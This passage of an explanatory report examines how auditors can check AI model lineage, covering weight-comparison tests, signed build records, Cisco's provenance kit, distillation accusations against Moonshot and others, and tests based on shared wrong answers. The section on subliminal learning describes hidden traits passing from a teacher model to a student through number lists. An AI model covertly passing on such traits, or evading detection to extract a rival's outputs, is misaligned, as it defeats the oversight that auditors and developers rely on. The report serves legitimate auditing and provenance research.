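Reducing a table of millions of weights to one standard deviation discards most of the evidence. Two unrelated tables can easily have the same standard deviation, but their individual weights won't line up. Zhang and Goldstein test for that alignment, starting with the embedding table, which stores a list of n numbers for each token in the vocabulary.

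Their method takes the tokens that both vocabularies contain and calculates the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. If one model descends from the other, this rotation should leave each of the n positions almost where it was, or merely reorder them. If the models are unrelated, it should look random. The method measures how close the rotation comes to a simple reordering by a number c, which can't exceed n, and converts it into an approximate upper limit on the p-value:

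p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! accounts for the method picking the best of n! possible reorderings. For a model with n = 896, the natural logarithm of n! is about 5,199. A score of c = 94.5 gives c²/2 = 4,465, so the limit is above 1 and the result is uninformative. A score of c = 179.6 gives 16,128, and the limit falls to about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

Those two scores come from an experiment showing that this comparison can work even when two models use different tokenizers, as Pangu and Qwen do. Zhang and Goldstein gave a small Qwen model a new tokenizer, deleted its embedding table and trained a new table from scratch, keeping the model's other weights as the starting point. The relationship was undetectable after 1.6 billion tokens (c = 94.5) but unmistakable after 3.3 billion (c = 179.6), evidently because the new table had to fit the layers that the model had kept.

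The method also identified two mixture-of-experts models that Alibaba had openly upcycled from smaller ones, and it scored perfectly on LeafBench. But a match could mislead an auditor, because the method counts two models as related if they start from the same random weights, even if they then train on different data. In principle, two developers could produce a match by running the same public training code with the same default seed.

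Nobody appears to have settled the dispute to both sides' satisfaction. Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE among "models of unclear origin" in the February 2026 version of their paper. They also stress that their method can provide evidence of copying but is not a means of accusing anyone directly.

### What each side needed to show

Both accusers had the weights of both models, so they could have gone beyond summary statistics. Ko needed a score that was high for Solar and GLM but low for unrelated models, and one comparison with Phi would have shown that his score didn't meet that requirement. Yoon and colleagues' score could tell models apart to some extent, but they still needed either a test that aligns individual weights or the score's distribution over many unrelated models. Those models would have to be similar in size and design, for the same reasons that the choice of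 controls was decisive in the next-word test. *Independence Tests for Language Models* had appeared five months before their accusation, and its second version includes a way to compare models with different architectures.

An accused developer has a harder task, because comparing weights can't prove independence. A test that finds no match may have missed a disguised copy, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of changes could escape theirs. The developer therefore has to show where its weights came from. The best evidence is early checkpoints, especially if an outsider can confirm that they begin with random weights and lead step by step to the released model. Upstage offered material of this kind within a day. Huawei could answer the remaining doubts in the same way, but if it only denies copying, it is just repeating its account of how it trained the model.

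Outsiders could examine these accusations because both companies had published their weights. The purchasing manager's vendors keep theirs private, so she would have to ask them to give their weights to a third party she trusts, who could run the tests and tell her only the p-values.

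## Signed build records and the base model of Composer 2

A vendor that keeps its weights private can still give customers a written record of what it built its model from. Software companies already publish such records for ordinary programs, and outsiders can partly verify them. When Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, launched its model Composer 2, it did not name the model it was built on. An outside developer identified that model by intercepting Cursor's network traffic.

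### How the base model came to light

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026. In *Introducing Composer 2*, it attributed the improvement over earlier versions to "our first continued pretraining run". Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so continuing it requires an existing model. The announcement didn't name that model.

A developer who posts as Fynn identified Composer 2's base model within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displays outgoing requests, and one request contained a model identifier ending in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Cursor had blocked such interception for its previous model and soon blocked it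 for Composer 2.

Cursor and Moonshot both confirmed that the base model was Kimi. The identifier alone could not establish this, because a vendor chooses its own labels and can leave an old one on a new model. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed it the same day, and Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it had been a mistake not to mention the base model. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced, and added that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership".

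Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2, which Willison quotes, requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have initially met the attribution terms for K2.5.

Cursor then published the missing information in *A technical report on Composer 2*, where Rush named Kimi K2.5 as the base and thanked its developers. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor chose it after testing candidates on measures including coding knowledge and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor continued pretraining it on mostly code, then updated all its weights with reinforcement learning. The next version, Composer 2.5, also uses Kimi K2.5, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is now training new models from scratch.

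eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Robinson said only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base. That share doesn't measure how much Composer 2 depends on Kimi, because reinforcement learning uses much of its computing to generate practice attempts, and the weights it adjusts began as Moonshot's. Someone who asked both models to review the same code would get one review from Kimi and another from a model derived from it.

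The purchasing manager might not be able to identify her vendors' base models the way Fynn did. If a vendor's own servers call the model, the identifier never passes through her computer, so she would have to ask for a record.

### How a signed record works

The record starts with a digest of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character digest for a file of any size. The digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so equal digests are, for practical purposes, proof that the files are identical.

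A statement then connects the digests by listing the inputs (such as a parent model's weights, the datasets and the training code), the build steps, and the digests of the output files.

The developer signs the statement with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one character of the statement, the check fails. The public key must also be tied to a known person or organisation. Sigstore, a free signing service, does this by having the signer log in with an existing account, such as a company email account. It then issues a certificate that links the account to a new key and expires after ten minutes. The signer can delete the private key after signing so that no one can steal it later.

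Finally, Sigstore enters the signature in a public log. The entry's timestamp shows that the developer signed before the certificate expired. The log's structure also ties every entry to the ones before it, so anyone who has been monitoring the log can detect a change to an old entry. A company can search the log for statements that someone else signed in its name.

A developer could also record the digest of a training order in such a log, and later prove that it was older than a rival's model without having revealed the order in advance.

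### The standards and their current state

The Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool calculates a digest of each file in a model and signs the list of digests, using either Sigstore or the developer's own keys. NVIDIA has used this format to sign models in its catalogue. The signed list shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it needn't include anything about how the developer made them.

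OpenSSF's SLSA standard (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a build attestation, a signed statement of how a build service turned particular inputs into a particular output. At Level 1, the statement only has to exist. At Level 2, a hosted build service signs it, and at Level 3 the service must also keep its signing key out of reach of the people whose software it builds. SLSA's designers had ordinary software in mind, which may take minutes to build, while training a model can take weeks on thousands of processors. Even Level 3 requires only a best effort to list every input.

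A bill of materials lists a product's components. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both have added fields for AI models.

| Format | Main contents | Place for a parent model | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF model signing | File digests | None required | Version 1.0 since April 2025 |
| SLSA | Inputs, build steps, build service | List of inputs | Three build levels since April 2023, designed for software |
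| CycloneDX | Components and their properties | "Pedigree" field | AI models since version 1.5, June 2023 |
| SPDX | Components and links between them | "Ancestor" link | AI models since version 3.0, April 2024 |

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to use these formats and how much information to enter. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* notes that many model repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of a model's origin or history. Publishers can also falsify the documentation, for instance by claiming that a modified copy of another model was trained from scratch.

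### Two invented records, line by line

Suppose the purchasing manager obtains these records from vendors A and B. Each digest shows only its first eight characters.

| Line | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Product weights | 7c1e90d2 | b94f03a7 |
| Tokenizer | 52fa118c | 52fa118c |
| Parent model | "Meridian 2", e81d6b35 | "Internal base v4", e81d6b35 |
| Training data | Supplier histories, 90bb27f4 | News archive, 3d17c85e |
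| Build steps | Fine-tuning | Continued pretraining, reinforcement learning |
| Outputs of other models | None | Blank |
| Signer | Hosted training service | Vendor B |
| Date in public log | 3 March | 9 May |

The digests of the two products' weights differ, so the vendors are running different files, but that is no evidence against a common origin. Fine-tuning changes the digest completely, so a lightly altered copy's digest is as different from its parent's as an unrelated model's would be. Saving the same weights in another file format would also produce a new digest. If the two digests had matched, both products would have contained the same model file.

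Both products use the same tokenizer. This is weak evidence of a common origin, because independent developers often reuse existing tokenizers. For example, StableLM and Pythia share one, although neither inherited weights from the other.

The **parent model** line gives different names but matching digests, so both vendors started from the same file. No other line in the table could have established this shared lineage. If vendor B had left the line out, the manager would have found only a shared tokenizer. If vendor B had compressed Meridian 2 first and listed the compressed file, the digests would have differed, and she would have needed a record for that file to trace it back to Meridian 2.

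The vendors trained their copies of the same base model on different material and in different ways. That may have made the copies' errors less alike, but the copies still have a common origin.

Vendor A claims to have used no outputs of other models, and a customer could hold it to that. Vendor B left the entry blank and so has made no claim either way. The manager should ask Vendor B whether it used any.

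The training service signed vendor A's build record, so vendor A would have had to deceive the service or get its help to falsify the build steps. Vendor B wrote its own account and could have falsified it without anyone else's help.

Vendor A's record is older, but both vendors list a third model as the parent, so the dates are no reason to suspect vendor B of copying vendor A.

Cursor's technical report describes several of these entries for Composer 2 in ordinary prose, including its base model and the build steps, but customers still have no digest to compare.

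### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature proves whose account or key signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true or complete. Cursor's March announcement included an accurate sentence about continued pretraining but didn't name the base model. If Cursor had signed it, the signature would still have been valid. Signing does make a false statement harder to disown, which would help a buyer whose contract requires a full list of parent models.

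When vendor B hosts its product, the manager never receives the weights, so she can't calculate their digest, and vendor B could sign a record for one model while running another. Attested hardware can address this problem. Some processors calculate a digest of the software and data loaded into a protected area and sign it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. With a suitable setup, the manager could confirm that the service answering her questions runs the weights identified in the record. Chips that attested a whole training run could similarly link the resulting model to every input file, so the vendor couldn't secretly omit the parent model's file.

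The chip's signature would not show where that file came from, though. If vendor B had first saved Meridian 2 in a new format, the chip would sign a digest that the manager would not recognize. The manager would also be relying on the chip's maker to keep the keys safe, possibly in a machine that the vendor owns and can take apart.

An outside auditor with confidential access could investigate the origin of an unfamiliar file by following the saved checkpoints back to the start of training, comparing the computing bills with the declared build steps, and testing the weights against likely parent models. She could then sign her own statement. If the vendors want to keep their parent models secret, she might state only whether the two products share one.

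*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard of evidence. To label two models as related, it requires official documentation that identifies the parent and the method, checkpoint verification, or an authoritative third-party analysis. Similar names and high similarity scores are not enough. By that standard, Fynn's discovery was an excellent lead, but Cursor's documentation established the relationship.

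### Checking a record against the weights

An auditor who has a model's weights can check its declared parent with the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that Cisco released in April 2026. Cisco sells security products, including ones for AI systems, so it benefits if buyers worry about where models come from. Its announcement cites Composer 2 as an example of the problem, but the kit works only on models whose weights the user has or can download, so customers can't use it on Composer 2.

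The first stage compares the architectures described in the models' configuration files, without loading the weights. Cisco says that models with identical specifications "can be confidently classified as related". In the same announcement, it correctly adds that a configuration file can't show whether a developer copied the weights or trained them independently. For instance, EleutherAI trained two versions of Pythia separately with the same design, and applying the rule literally would make one a derivative of the other. An auditor should therefore treat a match at this stage as a reason to run the second stage.

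The second stage calculates five similarity signals from the weights.

| Signal | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | Geometric relationships between the number lists that represent tokens |
| Embedding norm distribution | Sizes of those lists, which partly reflect how common each word was in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | Normalisation parameters |
| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights changes from layer to layer |
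| Weight-value cosine | Individual weights in a sample of corresponding layers |

The norm layer fingerprint and the layer energy profile resemble the measures that accusers used in the Solar Open and Pangu disputes, and such measures can give unrelated models high scores. The weight-value cosine is less prone to this problem because ordinary weights average about zero, so unrelated models should score near zero. Cisco says they do.

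The kit combines the signals into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a match. If it can't calculate a signal, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it leaves that signal out and gives the others more weight, which can change the verdict. If the five signals counted equally and scored 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the average would be 0.66, which is below the threshold. Leaving out the last signal would raise the average to 0.80 and produce a match. Cisco doesn't weight the signals equally, but an auditor should still check which ones went into a score.

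Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. Help Net Security reports an accuracy of 96.4%, a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%. These figures are consistent with the kit finding 52 of the related pairs, missing three, and wrongly matching one unrelated pair. With so few unrelated pairs tested, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 8%, which would be too high for screening a large market.

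Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a four-layer one or rebuilding a model's whole vocabulary. Such changes can explain the three misses but not the false match, which involved two unrelated models, neither made by changing the other.

The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned, compressed or renamed derivative in the test. It also distinguished OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of Meta's Llama design, from Llama 2. An auditor could compare each invented vendor's product with Meridian 2. High scores would support the two records, while a low score would suggest either a false entry or very heavy modification. She could also search Cisco's database of about 150 base models for undeclared parents, although the search would miss any parent that isn't in the database.

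Weights may also preserve evidence of other entries in a build record. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that researchers at the non-profit Unemployment Labs recovered traces of the random numbers that models' weights started from, then searched for the type of chip and the settings that would have generated them. The researchers say they tested 24 models with publicly declared training hardware and their result matched the declaration each time.

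The researchers matched most of the weights in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code to an older generation of chips and a small part to a newer one. We would expect this if Moonshot had reused existing weights and added a new part. Composer 2 may contain a similar mixture, because Cursor trained some added layers from scratch. If outside researchers confirm the method, it could help an auditor tell inherited parts of a model from new ones.

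### A model's country and its ancestry

Companies and governments often describe a model as American or Chinese according to who published it. In August 2026, Chang and colleagues, who work for Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, tested whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another publisher trains it further and renames it. They studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA openly built some of these from Alibaba's Qwen weights, and it built others from Meta's Llama weights or its own.

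They used two methods. Cisco's was the kit's weight-based score, without the architecture stage. VAIL's derives a fingerprint from the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens when it processes a fixed text. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a catalogue and calculated what share were Qwen models.

| Base weights | Cisco: average Qwen share of the 15 nearest | Range | VAIL: average Qwen share of the 100 nearest | Range |
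|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 7–33% | 28.1% | 0–54% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 7–33% | 20.4% | 1–38% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 3.9% | 0–18% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | | 14.9% | |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order, and chance is a very unlikely explanation (p = 0.00001 for Cisco's method and 0.00002 for VAIL's). Qwen models were not overrepresented around Google's or Meta's models, so the pattern isn't just a result of how many Qwen models the catalogues contain.

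The averages are much less useful for judging a single model. By Cisco's method, the Qwen-based and NVIDIA-based groups had the same range, so a share of 20% or 33% could come from a model in either group. The many Nemotron models in the catalogue may also have taken some of the nearest places from Qwen models. An auditor who suspects a particular parent would learn more by comparing the two models directly.

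The NVIDIA-based models are the most interesting group for a buyer who wants separate opinions, because they were closer to Qwen than the catalogue average in behaviour but not in weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the difference, but Chang and colleagues caution that the different catalogues and methods could also explain it. Their definition of provenance includes formal distillation but not training on synthetic data alone. A vendor following that definition could leave out a model whose outputs it had trained on and still consider its record complete. The purchasing manager should therefore ask separately which models' weights the vendor started from and which models' outputs it trained on.

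Cisco concludes that country labels are an incomplete guide to risk. Cisco sells security products, so this conclusion suits its business, and the researchers tested their own employers' methods. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the fingerprints, since NVIDIA's documentation already shows American releases built on Chinese weights. A buyer who chose one American and one Chinese product to get independent advice could end up with two products built on Qwen.

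The label is also a poor guide to who can see a customer's data. Composer 2 is built on a Chinese model, but according to Moonshot, Cursor runs it on Fireworks' platform. The hosting arrangements determine which companies, if any, can read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Chang and colleagues suggest that an AI bill of materials should list everyone with such access, along with the parent weights, teacher models and generators of synthetic data.

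## Distillation claims: Kimi K3 and Claude

An AI bill of materials can list the models whose outputs a developer trained on, but outsiders have few ways to check that entry. Distillation copies no weights, so a student model's files have different digests from the teacher's, and the two models' individual weights don't correspond. Moonshot, which made Composer 2's base model, planned to publish the weights of its newer Kimi K3. Even if Anthropic let an auditor compare them with Claude's, the comparison would not show whether Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's answers. The evidence has to come from the teacher's owner, who has records of requests to the model, or from similarities in how the two models behave.

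### The February accusation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests sought | Stated grounds for identifying the developer |
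|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies on political topics | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool and computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its product plans |

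MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%.

Anthropic published these totals, along with a description of the methods and one prompt similar to those it had seen. It didn't publish the logs or account records, so outsiders can't check who owned the accounts. It also didn't report any tests of the three companies' models.

OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI, in a letter to a congressional committee, accused DeepSeek of free-riding, and that Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model. The magazine asked all three accusers how the alleged conduct differed from their own use of other people's work, and none replied. Liu's CNN report, *Are China's 'AI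 tigers' cheating?*, noted that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations.

The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic supports US export controls on advanced chips, and it argues in its post that distillation explains much of the Chinese companies' progress, which would otherwise suggest that the controls were failing.

### What access logs leave open

Logs can show which requests Claude answered. To conclude that a particular model descends from Claude, an auditor also needs to know that the model's developer controlled the accounts that sent those requests, kept the replies and used them to train the model.

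Resellers make the accounts hard to attribute. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, so the network's address doesn't identify the customer behind a request. Metadata that leads to a named researcher is much better evidence, but only Anthropic and perhaps its partners have seen it.

Developers also query rivals' models to compare them with their own. Running ten benchmarks of 1,000 questions fifteen times each takes 150,000 requests, about as many as Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. The content of the requests is therefore better evidence of distillation than their number. Semafor reports that OpenAI looks for users who score its models' responses, try to extract the models' reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. DeepSeek allegedly prompted Claude to write out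 the reasoning behind answers it had already given. Benchmarks seldom require this, but the reasoning is useful training data.

Even proof that Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's outputs wouldn't show how much of its ability came from them. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the 13 trillion that Huawei said it used for Pangu Pro MoE. A small amount of text late in training can greatly change how a model reasons or writes code, but it can supply only a small part of the model's knowledge.

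A teacher model's owner could run an experiment to connect its logs to a finished model. Suppose the suspicious accounts keep making the same 20 requests, each with two equally good answers, and the owner tosses a coin for each request to decide which answer they receive. A model that never learned from those replies should match the coin tosses about half the time. The chance that it matches at least 18 of 20 is (190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰, or about 0.0002. As in the training-order test, the random draw makes control models unnecessary. The owner would have to deposit the list of coin tosses with someone else beforehand, so that it couldn't invent a list to fit the rival's model. Anthropic's February post mentions no experiment of this kind.

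### The claim about Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Soon afterwards Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that he had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced public model, to develop K3. He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between access routes to avoid detection. According to @IT (2026), a Japanese technology site, he gave no source or technical basis for these claims.

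This claim is more specific than Anthropic's because it names both teacher and student, but it came with less evidence. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that Moonshot denied it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had also distilled OpenAI's models. The accusation could still have had consequences. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that on the same day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government could impose sanctions over stolen intellectual property within weeks.

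Anthropic gave more detail in September, when it accused at least seven Chinese developers of distillation. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the September totals as 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot between May and July. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's replies as Kimi's.

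These figures support the general claim that Moonshot collected a great deal of Claude's output, but not the specific claim about Fable. Most of the forwarded requests went to Claude's Opus models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says in its introduction that only one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Infobae reports that another developer, Zhipu, tried to distill Fable but gave up because the model's defences were too strong. If that is the one case, Anthropic's report contains no example of Moonshot distilling Fable. This doesn't refute Kratsios, because Anthropic published only selected cases and he may have had other information.

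Anthropic's total for Moonshot includes requests made up to the end of July, but those made after 16 July can't have contributed to the model that Moonshot announced that day.

The same problem affects a later accusation from OpenAI. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models and links a core part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware reports that the campaign involved 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users and peaked on 24 and 25 July, after K3's announcement. OpenAI didn't say how often the extraction succeeded, which models it targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

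Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* points out that Anthropic's findings don't mean the Chinese models are copies of Claude, and cites unnamed experts who argue that distillation alone can't explain how fast those models are improving. That doubt is reasonable, but it concerns how much distillation contributed, not whether it happened.

### The October reports about GPT-6 Astra

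In late October, The Information reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*, the report cited people with direct knowledge of the matter and named two student models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017. Moonshot, DeepSeek and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) says that publicly available technical evidence has not verified the allegations.

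OpenAI's September post adds little support. OpenAI had stopped the campaign it described by 28 July and only began releasing Astra in September, so those requests probably went to earlier models. The requests make it more plausible that people at Moonshot would try to distil Astra, but they don't show that anyone did.

People with direct knowledge could be right about all of this, but an auditor can't question them and has no logs or test results to examine. To get evidence that doesn't depend on the accusers, she has to compare the models' behaviour.

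### Shared wrong answers to obscure questions

An auditor should start by running the suspect model's published weights herself if she can. If Moonshot's service forwarded some requests to Claude, an auditor who tested Kimi through that service might have compared Claude with itself.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, proposes a test based on facts that a model can't work out and so must have memorised, such as the year a little-known museum opened. Li wrote 1,400 such questions in seven levels of obscurity, mainly to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. To look for relationships, Li compared models on 400 questions from the fifth and sixth levels using three measures:

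**Jaccard similarity** = questions both models answer correctly / questions at least one answers correctly

**Lift** = questions both answer correctly / number expected if their successes were independent

**Hallucination similarity** = questions on which both give the same wrong answer / questions on which both give a wrong answer

Suppose model A answers 200 of the 400 questions correctly, model B answers 240 correctly, and both are right on 160. At least one of them is right on 200 + 240 − 160 = 280 questions, so the Jaccard similarity is 160/280, or 0.57. If their successes were independent, they would both be right on 200 × 240 / 400 = 120 questions, so the lift is 160/120, or 1.33. If both also answer 50 questions incorrectly and give the same wrong answer to 10 of them, the hallucination similarity is 10/50, or 0.20. Questions that either model declines to answer don't count.

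Jaccard similarity is high for any two models that answer most questions correctly. Lift corrects for this, but it treats all 400 questions as equally hard, so unrelated models will still score above 1 if both tend to answer the questions about better-known facts correctly. Lift also can't rise far above 1 for strong models. If two models each answer 90% of the questions correctly, their lift can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

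Li considers hallucination similarity the most informative measure. Unrelated models seldom give the same wrong year for a museum's opening, for example, because many wrong years are possible.

| Pair | Questions both got wrong | Hallucination similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | Not stated | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 | Not stated | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | Not stated | 0.23 |
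| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 69 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 33 | 0.09 |
| Models from different companies (median) | 10 or more | 0.00 |

Anthropic has described Opus 4.1 as an update of Opus 4 made by further training, so the relationship between those two models is known. Li treats GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro as sharing weights but acknowledges that outsiders can't verify such relationships between closed models.

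Li reads scores of at least 0.30, together with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.60, as a sign of the same base weights. Scores from 0.10 to 0.30 suggest further training or distillation from a common ancestor, and lower scores suggest a new training run. With so few wrong answers to compare, a single match can change the result. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro matched on seven of 69, and one fewer match would have classed them as separate training runs. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 matched on three of 33, and one more would have classed them as related.

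Heavy later training weakens hallucination similarity in particular. Asked when a museum opened, a model might give 1923 a 12% probability and 1931 a 10% probability. Li's settings always select the more probable answer, so a small change in the model's weights can switch its answer from 1923 to 1931. The same change wouldn't alter an answer with a 90% probability. Developers may also train a model to decline to answer when its confidence is low, which removes questions from the comparison. The newer Opus models decline much more often. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both answered incorrectly on only 15 questions, and none of their wrong answers matched. A low score therefore can't distinguish a new model from an old one that its developer has retrained heavily.

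A high score between models from different companies is hard to interpret. GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.32, which is seven matches out of 22, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored 0.38. Li says that both pairs deserve a closer look but that there are too few questions to rule out an innocent explanation. Both pairs also stood out in a search of about 14,000, and some pairs in a search that large will score high by chance. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored between 0.36 and 0.50 against four models from four companies. Li suspects that Baidu trained it on the outputs of several models, but some of the shared answers could be mistakes that are common on the web.

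Li set the limits using pairs of models thought to share weights and pairs from different companies, so the limits don't show how a distilled model with its own weights would score. Finding that out would require an experiment with a known teacher and student.

These questions would also be poorly suited to comparing K3 with Claude. Li placed a question in the fifth level if Kimi K2.5 answered it correctly and a smaller Qwen model didn't, and in the sixth if Gemini 3.1 Pro answered it correctly and Kimi K2.5 didn't. Kimi K2.5 was therefore right on the fifth level and wrong on the sixth by design, and its successors may partly repeat that pattern.

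A bigger problem is that the requests Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February mostly concerned coding and tool use. A student model could learn a lot about programming from the replies without learning anything about museums, so a low score wouldn't clear Moonshot of distillation. The auditor would do better to look for unusual mistakes in the kinds of tasks the accounts requested and check how often equally capable control models make them. The subject also matters to the purchasing manager, because a model that learned only coding from Claude might still forecast her supplier's deliveries largely independently of it.

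### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Distillation can also transfer traits that don't appear in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. After this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

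The trait generally didn't pass between different base models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could transfer traits to each other. According to an OpenAI developer, those two had started from the same initial weights.

The mathematics explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and the teacher's then change by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs now differ by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. To check whether this brings it closer to the teacher, multiply that direction by Δ:

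Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so to a first approximation the step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, even if the input is unrelated to owls. A student with different starting weights has a different table J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Later researchers reproduced the effect but found limits to it. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different biases would have chosen differently. Even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that a modified version, which uses ordinary written replies instead of numbers, also works between different models. Shared starting weights therefore seem to matter most when the data has no meaning that could carry the trait.

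An auditor who can fine-tune a suspect model could use this to test its lineage. She would give the other model an unusual preference, have it generate numbers, and train the suspect on them. If the suspect acquired the preference and control models didn't, that would be good evidence of shared starting weights. If the suspect didn't acquire it, that would be only weak evidence against shared weights, because the effect is fragile.

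This test checks whether two models started from the same weights. Neither Kratsios nor anyone else has alleged that about Kimi and Claude. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's replies, K3 probably inherited mainly what those replies expressed, such as ways of reasoning and writing code. Comparing the two models' hidden preferences on unrelated subjects would therefore be a poor way to detect the connection.

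### When a model gives another model's name

People often cite a simpler kind of evidence, which is that a model gives a competitor's name when asked what it is. In December 2024, for example, users found that DeepSeek V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT.

A model can't look up its own history, so it answers questions about its identity with whatever its training text and instructions make likely. Since late 2022, people have posted many of ChatGPT's replies online, including many in which it gives its name. A developer who collects web pages will pick up some of these replies without sending OpenAI a request. Suppose 60% of models distilled from ChatGPT sometimes called themselves ChatGPT, and 30% of other models did too. Seeing a model use the name would then only double the odds that it was distilled from ChatGPT, raising a probability of 10% to about 18%.

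A model correctly calling itself Kimi is also weak evidence that it was not distilled from Claude. A developer who distils Claude can delete every reply that contains the word "Claude" before training, or instruct the finished model to call itself Kimi.

If Moonshot forwarded customers' questions to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, then when a customer asked Kimi what it was and the reply named Claude, Claude may have written that reply, and it would have been true. The reply would then be evidence about how Moonshot ran its service, but not about how it trained Kimi.

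## How proprietary layers change the results of these tests

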